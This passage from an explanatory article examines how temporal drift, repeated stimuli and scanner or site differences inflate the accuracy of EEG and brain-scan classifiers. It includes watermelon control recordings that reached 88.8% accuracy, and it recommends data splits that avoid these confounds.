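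They also applied networks trained on responses to the photographs to recordings from the blank screens between blocks. If drift were important, the networks should have assigned each blank to the class shown just before or after it. They did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. This is weaker evidence against drift than it seems, because a network trained only on responses to pictures may behave unpredictably when there is no picture.

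Their best accuracy came from activity between 55 and 95 Hz, which they considered too fast for slow drift to affect. But the strength of a fast rhythm can change slowly, just as a high note can gradually get louder. Fast EEG also contains muscle activity, which is why Zhang and Luck removed everything above 30 Hz in their main analyses. A person whose forehead gradually tensed during the session could produce a different level of fast activity in each block.

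The strongest evidence against the 2017 claim is that both teams got chance accuracy when they mixed the classes and used the real labels. Palazzo and colleagues attribute this to the mixed design, which they believe weakens the brain's responses. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, collected 20 times as much data from one person, with 1,000 presentations of each of the 40 classes in random order. Accuracy was only slightly above chance, though the difference was statistically significant. EEG does seem to contain some information about the class, but far less than the original figure suggested.

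### Recordings from watermelons

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded from ten watermelons, which have no brain signal, for more than an hour each. They then split the recordings into segments and labelled them as if the watermelons had taken part in well-known experiments. A simple network classified segments into 40 image classes with 88.8% accuracy.

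They did the same for experiments on emotion and on listening to one of two speakers. These experiments had several blocks per class, so the team could also keep whole blocks out of the training data.

| Imitated experiment | Same blocks in training and test | Whole blocks held out | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 88.8% | Not possible | 2.5% |
| Emotion | 88.7% | 24.7% | 25% |
| Listening | 82.7% | 50.0% | 50% |

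High accuracy was possible in every frequency band, so filtering doesn't reliably fix the problem. The watermelon results show that this combination of experimental design and data split can produce accuracies like the published ones without a brain. They don't prove that the human results contained no brain signal, because drift may be easier to detect when there is no brain activity to obscure it. If the electrodes at the back happened to drift most, a perfectly faithful heatmap for the watermelon classifier would highlight the area where a person's visual cortex would be.

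For images, a fair compromise would be to show each class in at least two separate blocks, then train on some blocks and test on the others. This would keep the strong responses that Palazzo and colleagues want from grouped pictures and make the time of recording much less useful to the network.

Mixing the classes doesn't remove every confound. In *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025) examined a dataset in which ten people saw the same 72 pictures 72 times each. If responses to one picture appear in both the training and test data, a network can learn to recognise that picture without learning anything general about its category. Kilgallen and colleagues tested each trained network on both familiar and new pictures, and estimate that published models' accuracies were too high by 4.46% to 7.42%. Networks could also identify meaningless,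 made-up categories. Keeping all responses to a picture in either the training data or the test data avoids this problem.

Clinical classifiers are harder to protect from artefacts, because each person belongs to only one class. Keeping each person's scans in the same data split, as Tinauer and colleagues did, stops a network from succeeding by recognising individuals, but it doesn't help if patients and controls tended to be scanned at different hospitals or on different scanners. The equivalent of an eye-only classifier would predict the diagnosis from the hospital, the scanner model and an estimate of head movement, without using the image.
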